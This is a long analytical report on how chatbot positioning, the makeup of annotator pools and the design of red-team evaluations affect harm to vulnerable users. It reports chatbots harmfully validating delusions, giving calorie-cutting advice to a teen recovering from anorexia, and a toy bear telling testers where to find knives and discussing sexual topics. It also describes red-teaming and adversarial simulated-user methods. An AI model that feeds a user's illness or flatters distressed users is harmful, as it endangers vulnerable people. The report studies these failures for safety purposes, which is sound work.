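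Positioning only partly explains who uses a chatbot for company. Suppose an assistant has 500 million users and 2% of them use it for company, while a companion app has 5 million users and 80% do. The assistant then has 10 million of these users and the app has 4 million. Positioning strongly affects how concentrated these users are, but most of them may still be using a product that wasn't marketed as a companion. Regulators have also acted against general assistants. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

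### Shares of users and shares of messages

Vulnerable people may also use a product more than others do. If p is the vulnerable share of users, and each vulnerable user sends k times as many messages as each other user, then:

vulnerable users' share of messages = (p × k) ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)

If 5% of users are vulnerable and each sends six times as many messages as a non-vulnerable user, vulnerable users send 24% of all messages (0.30 ÷ 1.25).

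Whether a group's share of users or its share of messages matters more depends on the harm. If every reply carries a small risk of being dangerous, the number of dangerous replies that reach vulnerable people depends on how many messages they send. But to measure how many people have become dependent on a chatbot, a developer has to count users, not messages. The heaviest users also have the most influence on any training based on engagement.

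OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT seem to show the opposite, since signs of suicidal planning or intent appeared in a smaller share of messages than of weekly users. But a person in crisis may also send hundreds of messages about homework or recipes, which lower the share of messages with those signs.

According to Rijo, Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, said in October 2026 that it had about 12 million monthly users and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day. A minority of users could account for most of that time. For example, if a fifth of users spent eight hours a day on the app and the rest spent half an hour, the average would also be 120 minutes, and that fifth would account for 80% of the time. Adams gave no such breakdown, and did not say whether he measured the average before or after the company stopped minors from chatting freely.

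Limits on use can change each group's share of messages without changing who the users are. In the example above, if a cap meant that vulnerable users sent twice as many messages as other users instead of six times as many, their share of messages would fall from 24% to about 10%. Such caps can reduce the income of a company that earns money each time it shows an advertisement, because its heaviest users would see fewer of them. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025, and its advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026.

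### One model, resold for new audiences

A model can gain a new population of users without changing. Developers of general-purpose models sell access to other companies, which add a persona, a name and a price, and find their own customers.

Talking toys are a good example. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported on its tests of Kumma, a teddy bear that the company FoloToy had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told the testers where to find knives and matches, and it discussed sexual topics in longer conversations. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy's access to its models.

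OpenAI's terms require ChatGPT users to be at least 13. Tests designed for those users therefore concern people who can read, mostly type, and chose the product themselves. The user of a toy bear with a chatbot inside may be four years old and unsure whether the bear is alive. A parent chooses the toy, so the packaging and advertising have to persuade the parent. A test pool with no small children violates positivity, so reweighting can't correct for their absence. Someone who understands how children talk and what they believe has to test the toy itself.

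The original developer has even less control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Character.AI cut costs by adapting such models instead of developing its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's account of Adams's declaration. Further training changes a model's behaviour, and a companion app also brings it different users. The original developer's safety results may then not hold for the modified model or its new users, and the developer can't suspend access the way OpenAI did with the teddy bear.

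### Character.AI and its reversal

Character.AI, founded by former Google researchers in 2021, became popular with teenagers. A 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn a 14-year-old boy into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's January 2026 suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky claims that the app's design elicits emotional attachment, so the case concerns how the product is presented as well as individual replies.

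In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The change took full effect on 25 November. The company was also trying to turn itself from an "AI companion" into a "role-playing platform", according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

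A company can't quickly undo the attachments its earlier positioning encouraged. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a bioethics professor's concern that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost access to Character AI's chatbots. The company phased in the cutoff over about a month, with a two-hour daily limit for minors. It identified minors partly by the type of character they chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Choosing a character that appeals mainly to children is evidence that the user is a minor, so the selection effect serves as an age check.

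It is unclear how much the audience changed. The states say that the restriction applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, that minors can get around it, and that it does not cover a feature called Stories. Adults kept using the product in the old ways after its description changed. In 2026, 404 Media still called Character.AI one of the most popular companion apps and noted that people had used it for romantic relationships as well as role-play.

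The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its monthly revenue had peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, nine months after the restriction took full effect, so the accounts don't support the conclusion that a companion app can't survive without its young users. Computing alone cost about $7 million a month that year. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said legal costs had contributed to its failure but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

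Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of more than $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Existing users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, so the buyer would take over the users attracted over several years by the way the platform used to be presented.

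*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the terms of Character.AI's sale. The company has since said that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. It can ensure this only if it knows which accounts belong to minors, and the states believe it has classified many of them as adult. They also warn that a buyer could reverse the restriction on minors because it is voluntary. In October the states had asked for age checks that don't rely only on declared birthdates and for the removal of characters posing as therapists or doctors. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft contract included none of their conditions, though the court can still impose some when it rules on the sale.

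### What companion-chatbot laws cover

Some states now have laws written for these products. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities rather than its advertising. The law covers an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like traits and sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

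A general assistant with a memory could meet that definition even if its developer sells it as a tool. This fits the finding that people also come to use assistants as companions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but ChatGPT is unlikely to qualify because people also use it for other things. The law also exempts video-game characters that can't discuss unrelated or sensitive subjects, and voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to elicit emotional responses.

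The definition doesn't take into account who the users are. The operator of an app where 1% of users are vulnerable has the same basic duties as the operator of one where 30% are, including having a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. Extra duties, such as reminding users to take a break every three hours, apply only to users the operator knows are minors. An operator with weak age checks will know of fewer minors. Adults don't get these reminders, even if they are isolated or grieving.

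Resold models and toys don't fit the definition neatly either. The duties fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which for the teddy bear would be the toymaker, not OpenAI. A toy that forgets each conversation might not be covered by the law at all, because it can't sustain a relationship from one session to the next, even though children grow attached to ordinary teddy bears that have no memory.

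US state legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, writing for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that many of them copy ineffective measures from social media law, such as age verification and blanket bans, and recommends parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards instead. Parental controls would help a child whose parents know about the app, but not a lonely adult. Kentucky's lawsuit relies mainly on general consumer-protection and privacy law, which can apply to a chatbot whether or not it is defined as a companion.

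## Whose preferences are models trained on, and who is missing?

A product's presentation affects who uses it, but its model has usually been trained on the preferences of people who never saw the advertising. The fullest public descriptions of these people date from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they are more useful as history than as a guide to current practice.

### The early pools

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI screened them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model replies, and OpenAI compared their answers with those of its own researchers, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote their own replies to sensitive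 prompts, and the researchers graded those replies. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

Nineteen of OpenAI's contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not health or loneliness. In a pool of 40 contractors, rare groups can be absent by chance. If 1% of the available workers were vulnerable, a random selection of 40 would have had a two-in-three chance of including none of them.

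The prompts came from a narrow group too. Most were from OpenAI's customers, who had joined through a waitlist that began with the company's own employees. The team used only the prompts these customers typed into a testing page, where it was easier to get informed consent, and left out traffic from their finished apps. Someone chatting with one of those apps would therefore have supplied neither the prompts nor the judgements.

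Anthropic's early pool was about as small. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that around 30 "select" workers received the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The Mechanical Turk workers, all based in the United States, usually supplied 80–85% of this group's comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that Anthropic looked for sophisticated and varied conversations, and mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Anthropic did not select workers for agreement with its researchers.

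### Attempts at breadth

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a public dataset for which the researchers recruited 1,500 adults born in 75 countries. The participants included samples from the United Kingdom and the United States chosen to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants talked to a selection of 21 models about topics of their choice and scored the replies. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whose preferences a result reflects.

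Kirk and colleagues used the data to test how much the choice of raters matters. They let a sample of people pick their favourite model, then measured how much other groups liked it. When only American men chose, people who weren't men tended to get a model they liked less. The model chosen by a sample of 100 white Americans suited the average American better than the one chosen by a representative sample of 100, but it suited non-white Americans less well.

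Participants also gave modestly lower scores to replies with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". A model trained on those scores would learn to avoid reminding people that they are talking to a machine. That might suit most users but be bad for someone who is becoming attached to a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues warn that people can prefer human-like chatbots even when that is against their own interests.

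PRISM is much broader than the early pools, but its participants were all English-speaking adults from Prolific, the paid-research site that also supplied the Character.AI volunteers. The sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a newer dataset with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators gave their own opinions instead of applying a company's rules. Half of them completed 26 conversations or fewer.

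The published descriptions don't show that this breadth extends to loneliness or distress. PRISM's basic questions cover age, gender, work, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, language and country, but not mental health. The closest thing to health data is in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which reports the demographics of 116 people who rated the safety of Google's chatbot, including whether they identified as disabled. Google acknowledged that these raters might not fully reflect its user base. A disability question could identify some people with mental illnesses, but it would miss healthy people who have no friends.

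### What companies disclose now

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The companies mostly explained how annotators compare replies. They gave few details about how they select and train annotators, or how annotators' backgrounds might influence the data. They also disclosed less about human feedback in recent documentation. The survey ends with GPT-5 in August 2025, so it doesn't cover the models most people use now.

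According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), the full-time annotators whom major companies employ are probably more careful than casual users and may come to value different things. But outsiders can't check this or find out how many of the annotators have ever been in the situations they are judging.

### How vulnerable people drop out

Developers have no need to exclude vulnerable people deliberately. Several ordinary requirements could have that effect, though the evidence that they do is uneven.

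| Requirement | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only | PRISM checked that participants were over 18 | Commercial pools have similar limits |
| Agreement with researchers | OpenAI used a soft cutoff of 75% | People whose distress changes their judgement fail more often |
| Research ethics | PRISM had ethics approval and informed consent | People in crisis are less likely to be invited or to volunteer |
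| Regular paid work | Anthropic sent its select workers tasks regularly and messaged them daily | Illness or crisis makes people stop |
| Consent to share data | OpenAI took prompts only where it had notified customers | People opt out when their conversations are about private distress |

Minors are the clearest example of a missing group, and reweighting can't correct for their absence. People in acute crisis are plausibly rare among the raters, because someone in that state is unlikely to compare chatbot replies for money.

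It is harder to tell whether lonely adults are missing, because the published surveys of annotators didn't measure loneliness. Screening for agreement probably removes few of them, since a lonely person would agree with the researchers about most summaries and emails. People can also do annotation work alone at home, at any hour, which might attract those who are isolated or disabled. Annotators could even be lonelier than average.

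### Judging a stranger's conversation

Annotators usually judge other people's conversations, which would leave a second gap even if every annotator were lonely. One sample prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper is a chat in which a person tells an assistant, "I'm feeling kind of down today." A contractor who ranks possible replies sees only the text and can't know whether that person has had a dull morning or is thinking about suicide. The contractor may also be in a good mood, and doesn't have to live with the advice.

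Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to mark replies that were potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the replies. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether a reply gave harmful advice or failed to discourage self-harm. Those are easier to answer from the text alone, but they don't cover replies that are harmless to most people and bad for the person who asked.

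*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outsiders miss. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both personas were more soothing than the default. The friend persona agreed more with the poster's view of events and offered fewer other ways of seeing them, while the therapist persona did the opposite.

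Ordinary raters rated the personas about equally helpful and desirable. When both clinically trained annotators agreed that a reply endorsed the poster's view, the majority of ordinary raters saw the endorsement only 60% of the time. They also saw endorsement in 14% of the replies where the trained annotators found none. Such ratings would do little to train a reward model to score the therapist's replies above the friend's.

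These raters were outsiders, so the result doesn't show what the people who wrote the posts would have noticed. The posters might notice more, because they know facts that the raters don't. But someone who is angry and wants to hear that they are right may be especially unlikely to object when a chatbot agrees. Asking vulnerable people what they prefer therefore doesn't necessarily show what is good for them.

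### What pooling does to a minority's preferences

Suppose that vulnerable people do know which reply is better for them. In the earlier example, most annotators chose a reply A 70% of the time, and vulnerable annotators chose it only 10% of the time. Let A be a validating reply, which agrees with the user, and B a challenging one. If p is the vulnerable share of annotators, the reward model learns from this pooled figure:

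share of choices that go to A = 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p

What the chatbot does with this also depends on the final stage of training. In the standard method that Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the developer maximises the reward score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The strength of the penalty is τ. For a choice between two replies, the result is:

odds of giving A after training = odds before training × e^(score gap ÷ τ)

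The table assumes that the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and that τ is 0.2. Both assumptions, like the preferences, are invented.

| Vulnerable share of annotators | Choices for the validating reply | Score gap | Validating replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 99% |
| 1% | 69.4% | 0.82 | 98% |
| 30% | 52% | 0.08 | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |

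If 1% of the general population is vulnerable, an annotator pool that mirrors the population barely changes the reward. A pool that mirrors a companion app where 30% of users are vulnerable changes it a lot, but the validating reply still scores highest. That stops only when more than a third of annotators are vulnerable, and then users who aren't vulnerable mostly get the reply they like less. No mix of annotators solves this, because the reward model gives each reply the same score whoever is reading it.

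The calculation also depends on vulnerable people disliking validation. If they chose the validating reply 90% of the time, a pool with 30% vulnerable annotators would choose it 76% of the time, and representing vulnerable people better would push the chatbot further towards agreeing with everyone.

### Reward models that can't see who is judging

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as income, mood or loneliness. They prove that, under hidden context, standard preference learning ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that an annotator prefers it to the alternatives.

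The rule counts how many people prefer a reply and largely ignores how much it matters to them. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the 80% who are well off loses one point of benefit in wasted time when the chatbot mentions the grant, and each of the other 20% gains twenty points. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 points per student on average, but four out of five annotators vote against it.

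Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method based only on such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited data. A comparison is recorded the same way whether someone slightly prefers a reply or depends on it for their safety. The two rankings agree under some conditions, for example if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. That is unlikely when one reply is pleasant for most people and dangerous for a few.

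As a partial remedy, they trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply. A wide range is a sign that people disagree about the reply for reasons missing from the model's input. They tested this on Anthropic's early data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the unsafe reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to get around safety training. One version of the new method, which judged each reply by the low end of its range, did so on 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

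The same approach might flag replies that a lonely minority judges differently, but only if someone in the pool disagrees. It also doesn't show who disagrees or whether they are right. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Other methods could make matters worse. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that give each annotator a reliability score based on how closely their choices follow a shared ranking. A vulnerable annotator who consistently preferred the challenging reply would get a low score, and their choices would count for less.

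### Does it matter who the annotators are?

Some evidence suggests that the make-up of the annotator pool matters little. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors without screening them, and this group's preferences were similar to the first group's. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of annotators in their training data and 69.6% accurate for other annotators. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the course of action they thought better in a series of scenarios, and their tendencies were consistent across the nationalities, ages and genders recorded.

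PRISM suggests the opposite, probably because it steered people towards values and controversial topics, where they disagree more. Neither side has compared lonely people with everyone else, which is the comparison that matters here. Ouyang and colleagues' second group came from the same vendors as the first, and the larger studies compare nationalities and age groups.

Coyne argues that whether annotators should be representative depends on what they are for. If their job is to extend the developer's own judgement to more cases, it makes no sense to complain that they are unrepresentative. He puts InstructGPT in this category, since OpenAI screened annotators for agreement and acknowledged that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. If their job is to provide evidence, a developer needs a representative sample of a community to learn what that community finds offensive,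 but a diverse sample to learn what harms people, because people in a particular situation often notice dangers that others miss. If annotators have authority, like a small legislature, they should be a random sample of the public, perhaps with extra influence for minorities.

On this account, whether a reply endangers someone with an eating disorder is mostly a question of evidence. A pool in which vulnerable people make up the correct 1% might satisfy the demand for democratic authority and still supply almost no information about the danger. A developer would learn more from 200 people who have had an eating disorder, or from the clinicians who treat them. Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for separate questions, which would let a developer consult these groups on this one. He admits that someone still has to decide how much each question counts when the answers conflict.

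Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that annotators' answers are always preferences, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and that small changes in wording can change the answers. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people can reliably pick the better of two clearly different replies, but list emotional support among the areas where opinions may be unstable.

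A filter that removes the most inconsistent annotators was tested on PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms. It reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If verdicts depend this much on unstable answers, recruiting a more varied pool could add noise without adding much information. However, the result doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Distress can make people inconsistent, so the filter might remove some of the people whose judgements are already scarce.

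By contrast, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) treats differences between annotators as human diversity, not as errors. It notes that choices between two replies tend to favour assertive replies, and recommends collecting ratings and written examples as well. The two positions are partly compatible. A developer could ask the same people the same question twice, a week apart. If lonely annotators gave the same unusual answer both times, it would be hard to dismiss as noise.

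### Rules, AI judges and clinicians

A developer might argue that who the annotators are matters less than it used to, because their tastes no longer decide how a model treats someone in distress. As described earlier, companies now write down principles and have AI models apply them, and OpenAI has worked with clinicians to define signs of crisis. A rule against encouraging self-harm works equally well whether 1% or 30% of annotators are vulnerable.

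This reply is strong for dangers that people already recognise. Chi and colleagues found that two AI judges with a detailed scoring guide agreed substantially with the clinically trained annotators, whereas ordinary raters often missed endorsement. For this problem, a good scoring guide seems more useful than a more representative crowd.

Coyne points out that in constitutional AI the developer's preferences enter through the choice of principles, which a model then interprets using what it learned from its original training text. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of the public chooses the principles instead. This gives the principles a better claim to legitimacy, but the group may be no more likely than the developer to foresee what a grieving user will ask.

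AI judges given only the text of a conversation have the same limited information as human annotators. Clinicians know more about what tends to follow a bad reply, though mainly from people who sought treatment. Companies publish too little to show how much current training relies on any of these sources. The amount of harm is also uncertain. Chi and colleagues showed that trained people and AI judges can recognise endorsement, but not how often it does harm, because they scored only the first reply to each post and did not follow the posters afterwards.

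## Do red-teaming and safety evaluations catch failures that vulnerable users meet?

Early red-teaming and safety evaluations were likely to miss the failures that vulnerable users meet, because few testers looked for them and scorers often couldn't recognise them. Newer tests do better, mainly because researchers now simulate vulnerable users instead of relying on a sample to include some.

### How many testers would it take?

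If a share p of people is in a given state, the chance that a random sample of n people includes none of them is:

P(none) = (1 − p)^n

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate applied to testers, a random pool of 300 would have a 64% chance of including nobody in that state, and a pool would need about 2,000 testers for a 95% chance of including at least one. These figures are only illustrative, because the rate is for one product's users in one week, not for testers.

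One such tester wouldn't reveal much either. If a chatbot gave a dangerous reply to one in 20 people in this state, a developer would need about 40,000 randomly chosen testers for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Nobody would run a test like that, and it would be wrong to recruit people in crisis for it. A much smaller team of healthy testers can instead imagine what someone in crisis might type, but the results depend on what they think of trying.

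### Who did the red-teaming?

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest public descriptions of a human red team. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, and they made 38,961 attempts to get its models to misbehave. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none was aged 18 to 24 and only two were 65 or older. Two-thirds had a college degree, about twice the national share. About 92% reported no disability, and one person reported a cognitive difficulty. The survey had no questions about loneliness or mental illness.

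About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. A random group of 50 people would have a 93% chance of including nobody in the state that has a prevalence of 0.15%.

The instructions may have mattered more than the workers' backgrounds. Anthropic asked them to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and most conversations lasted four turns or fewer. Warm replies that gradually worsen a delusion aren't obnoxious, and the harm takes more than four turns to develop. To protect the workers, Anthropic also let them choose topics within their own risk tolerance, so someone with a history of self-harm might well have avoided that topic, even though they knew it best. When reviewers labelled 1,000 of the attempts by topic, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common labels and self-harm was among the less common ones.

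These gaps could carry over into training, because the workers picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn and Anthropic trained a reward model on their choices.

Much less is public about who tests current models. OpenAI's account of its 2025 work on distress describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. Clinicians are much more likely than crowdworkers to recognise a reply that is bad for someone with mania, but those in OpenAI's network agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

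### The same reply, scored for different people

The clearest evidence that a scorer needs to know who is asking comes from the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues described earlier. Identical replies lost about two points out of seven when the judge knew the user was highly vulnerable.

The team chose eight themes, including debt, dieting and care for a parent. They used GPT-4o to turn real Reddit posts into general questions and kept six for each theme. Health and finance professionals, hired through Prolific, invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Three chatbots answered the questions without information about the client. OpenAI's o3 model then scored the answers with and without the client's profile.

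One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. She asks how someone could lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommends eating fewer calories than she burns, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist. The advice for people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional comes only at the end. The reply is sound advice for most adults, but the calorie targets and the weighing could trigger a relapse in this girl.

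The table gives the range of average scores across the three chatbots:

| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |

The biggest weakness is that nobody checked the AI judge against human experts. Its instructions also let it score highly vulnerable clients one point lower than the other scoring rules imply, and clients with low vulnerability one point higher. This could explain up to half of the two-point drop and all of the rise for the least vulnerable clients. The professionals also had to describe how unsafe advice could hurt each client, so these clients may be easier to hurt than real people with similar problems.

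A human expert might have judged some of the replies more generously. In another example, a delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the chatbot tells him to put the money in savings, where it would earn less than the debt costs him. But later in the same reply, the chatbot tells him to pay off high-interest debt. The anorexia example is much stronger, and readers can see the danger in it without an AI judge.

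Users who tell the chatbot about themselves may avoid only part of the problem. In a second study, the team added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They ranked the facts either by how relevant professionals thought they were or by how likely ordinary users said they were to mention them. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, because both groups mostly chose the same facts. With five facts in the question, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but they stayed about a point below the scores from the judge without a profile.

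This result is more convincing for health than for finance. The published gaps appear to count differences in either direction, so inconsistent scoring by the judge would produce a gap even if there were no real difference. After five facts, the gap in finance was 0.7 to 0.9 points for highly vulnerable clients, about the same as for clients with low vulnerability. In health it was still 1.3 to 1.4 points, nearly twice the gap for the least vulnerable. The study also relied on what people said they would disclose, and they may disclose less in practice, as when a teenager hides an eating disorder from a chatbot as well as from her family.

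### How a supportive reply can feed an illness

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* presents SIM-VAIL, the audit mentioned earlier that uses healthy and ill simulated users. It scores whole conversations, so it can catch harm that builds up gradually. Its designers were interested in replies that would be kind to most people but worsen a particular illness.

A scorer who looks only for cruelty or dangerous instructions would pass replies that can harm vulnerable users. Someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) may ask again and again whether a feared event will happen. A reassuring answer relieves the anxiety for a moment but teaches the person to ask again at the next doubt. Someone with depression who has been cancelling plans may take sympathy for their exhaustion as a reason to withdraw further. A chatbot that takes a suspicion seriously can make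 it more believable to someone with psychosis. Enthusiasm for a business idea can lead someone with mania to risk their savings on it.

The researchers created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission for a risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures of mental-health risk.

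Chatbot replies were most concerning for simulated users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for those with OCD. Risk generally rose as conversations went on, fastest for users with psychosis or mania. In some conversations, it fell again after a run of concerning replies.

The rise could be due only to the simulated user pushing harder over time. To check this, the researchers took about 500 conversations, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies were, on average, about 0.4 points less concerning than in the original conversations. So a bad early reply seems to make later ones worse, although the effect was modest.

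The chatbots behaved better with healthy simulated users, but the researchers had told those users to stick to everyday problems. A healthy user might think about quitting a job, while a user with psychosis might think about confronting imaginary persecutors. The difference in the chatbots' behaviour could therefore come from the illness, the riskier subject, or both.

Unlike Kempermann and colleagues, the SIM-VAIL team checked their AI judge against people. Twenty-seven doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States rated 375 exchanges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with each other's. The judge therefore matched a doctor's ratings about as well as another doctor would, but the doctors didn't agree closely with each other. They also saw one exchange at a time, so they did not check how the judge scored whole conversations. A psychiatrist on the team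 scored a third of the conversations in full and agreed with the judge more closely (0.73), but he had helped design the audit, so he wasn't an independent check.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.0 out of 10, followed by GPT-5 with 3.0, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude models had played the user and done the scoring, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below the others, but they did not retest the other chatbots this way.

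### What an adversarial user can't measure

SIM-VAIL instructed its simulated users to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure while staying in character, and a conversation could end as soon as they succeeded. This is a good way to find failures, but typical patients don't behave like this, so it doesn't show how often the failures happen to real people.

How often failures happen depends on both the failure rate and how common each kind of user is, as in the earlier formula for expected harm. Suppose a chatbot fails in half of its conversations with a simulated adversarial user who has mania, but in only 5% of its conversations with real people who have mania. If one real conversation in 10,000 involves mania, there will be five failures per million conversations. If real users pushed as hard as the simulated one, there would be 50. These figures are invented, and an adversarial audit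 would provide only the first, the failure rate with the simulated user. Such an audit also deliberately overrepresents rare illnesses. Two-fifths of SIM-VAIL's conversations involved psychosis or mania, whereas OpenAI saw possible signs of these in 0.07% of weekly users.

The SIM-VAIL paper describes its results as a "risk floor". That is fair for the range of problems, since 30 profiles can't cover every illness or culture. But the results don't set a minimum for the rate of harm, because that rate could be far lower among people who aren't trying to make the chatbot fail.

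*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested fifteen models in late 2025 with the same script of 30 messages, one per day, in which a stressed, isolated and sleepless man slides into psychosis. The messages don't adapt to overcome a chatbot's resistance, so every model faces the same user. But the man gets worse whatever the chatbot says, so the script can't show whether a good reply would have helped.

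### A test that OpenAI added after release

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides the best evidence from a company's own practice. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a deliberately difficult test of how its models respond to signs of psychosis, mania or delusions. The 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable replies 27.3% of the time, and the version that replaced it on 3 October did so 92.6% of the time. On a similar new test of emotional reliance, the scores were 50.7% and 97.6%.

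Neither test existed when OpenAI released the August model. OpenAI did have tests for self-harm, and the model scored 87.4% on replies to people who expressed an intention to harm themselves and 80.5% on requests for self-harm instructions. Someone who saw only those scores would have had little reason to suspect that the model handled delusions poorly. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for new models.

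The 27.3% score comes from a test that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled poorly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. So the score doesn't mean that ChatGPT responded badly to almost three-quarters of people with psychosis. It also isn't comparable with the 87.4% for self-harm, because the tests differ in difficulty. The score does show that OpenAI's standard tests had left out an important kind of conversation, and that the model often failed in the hard cases.

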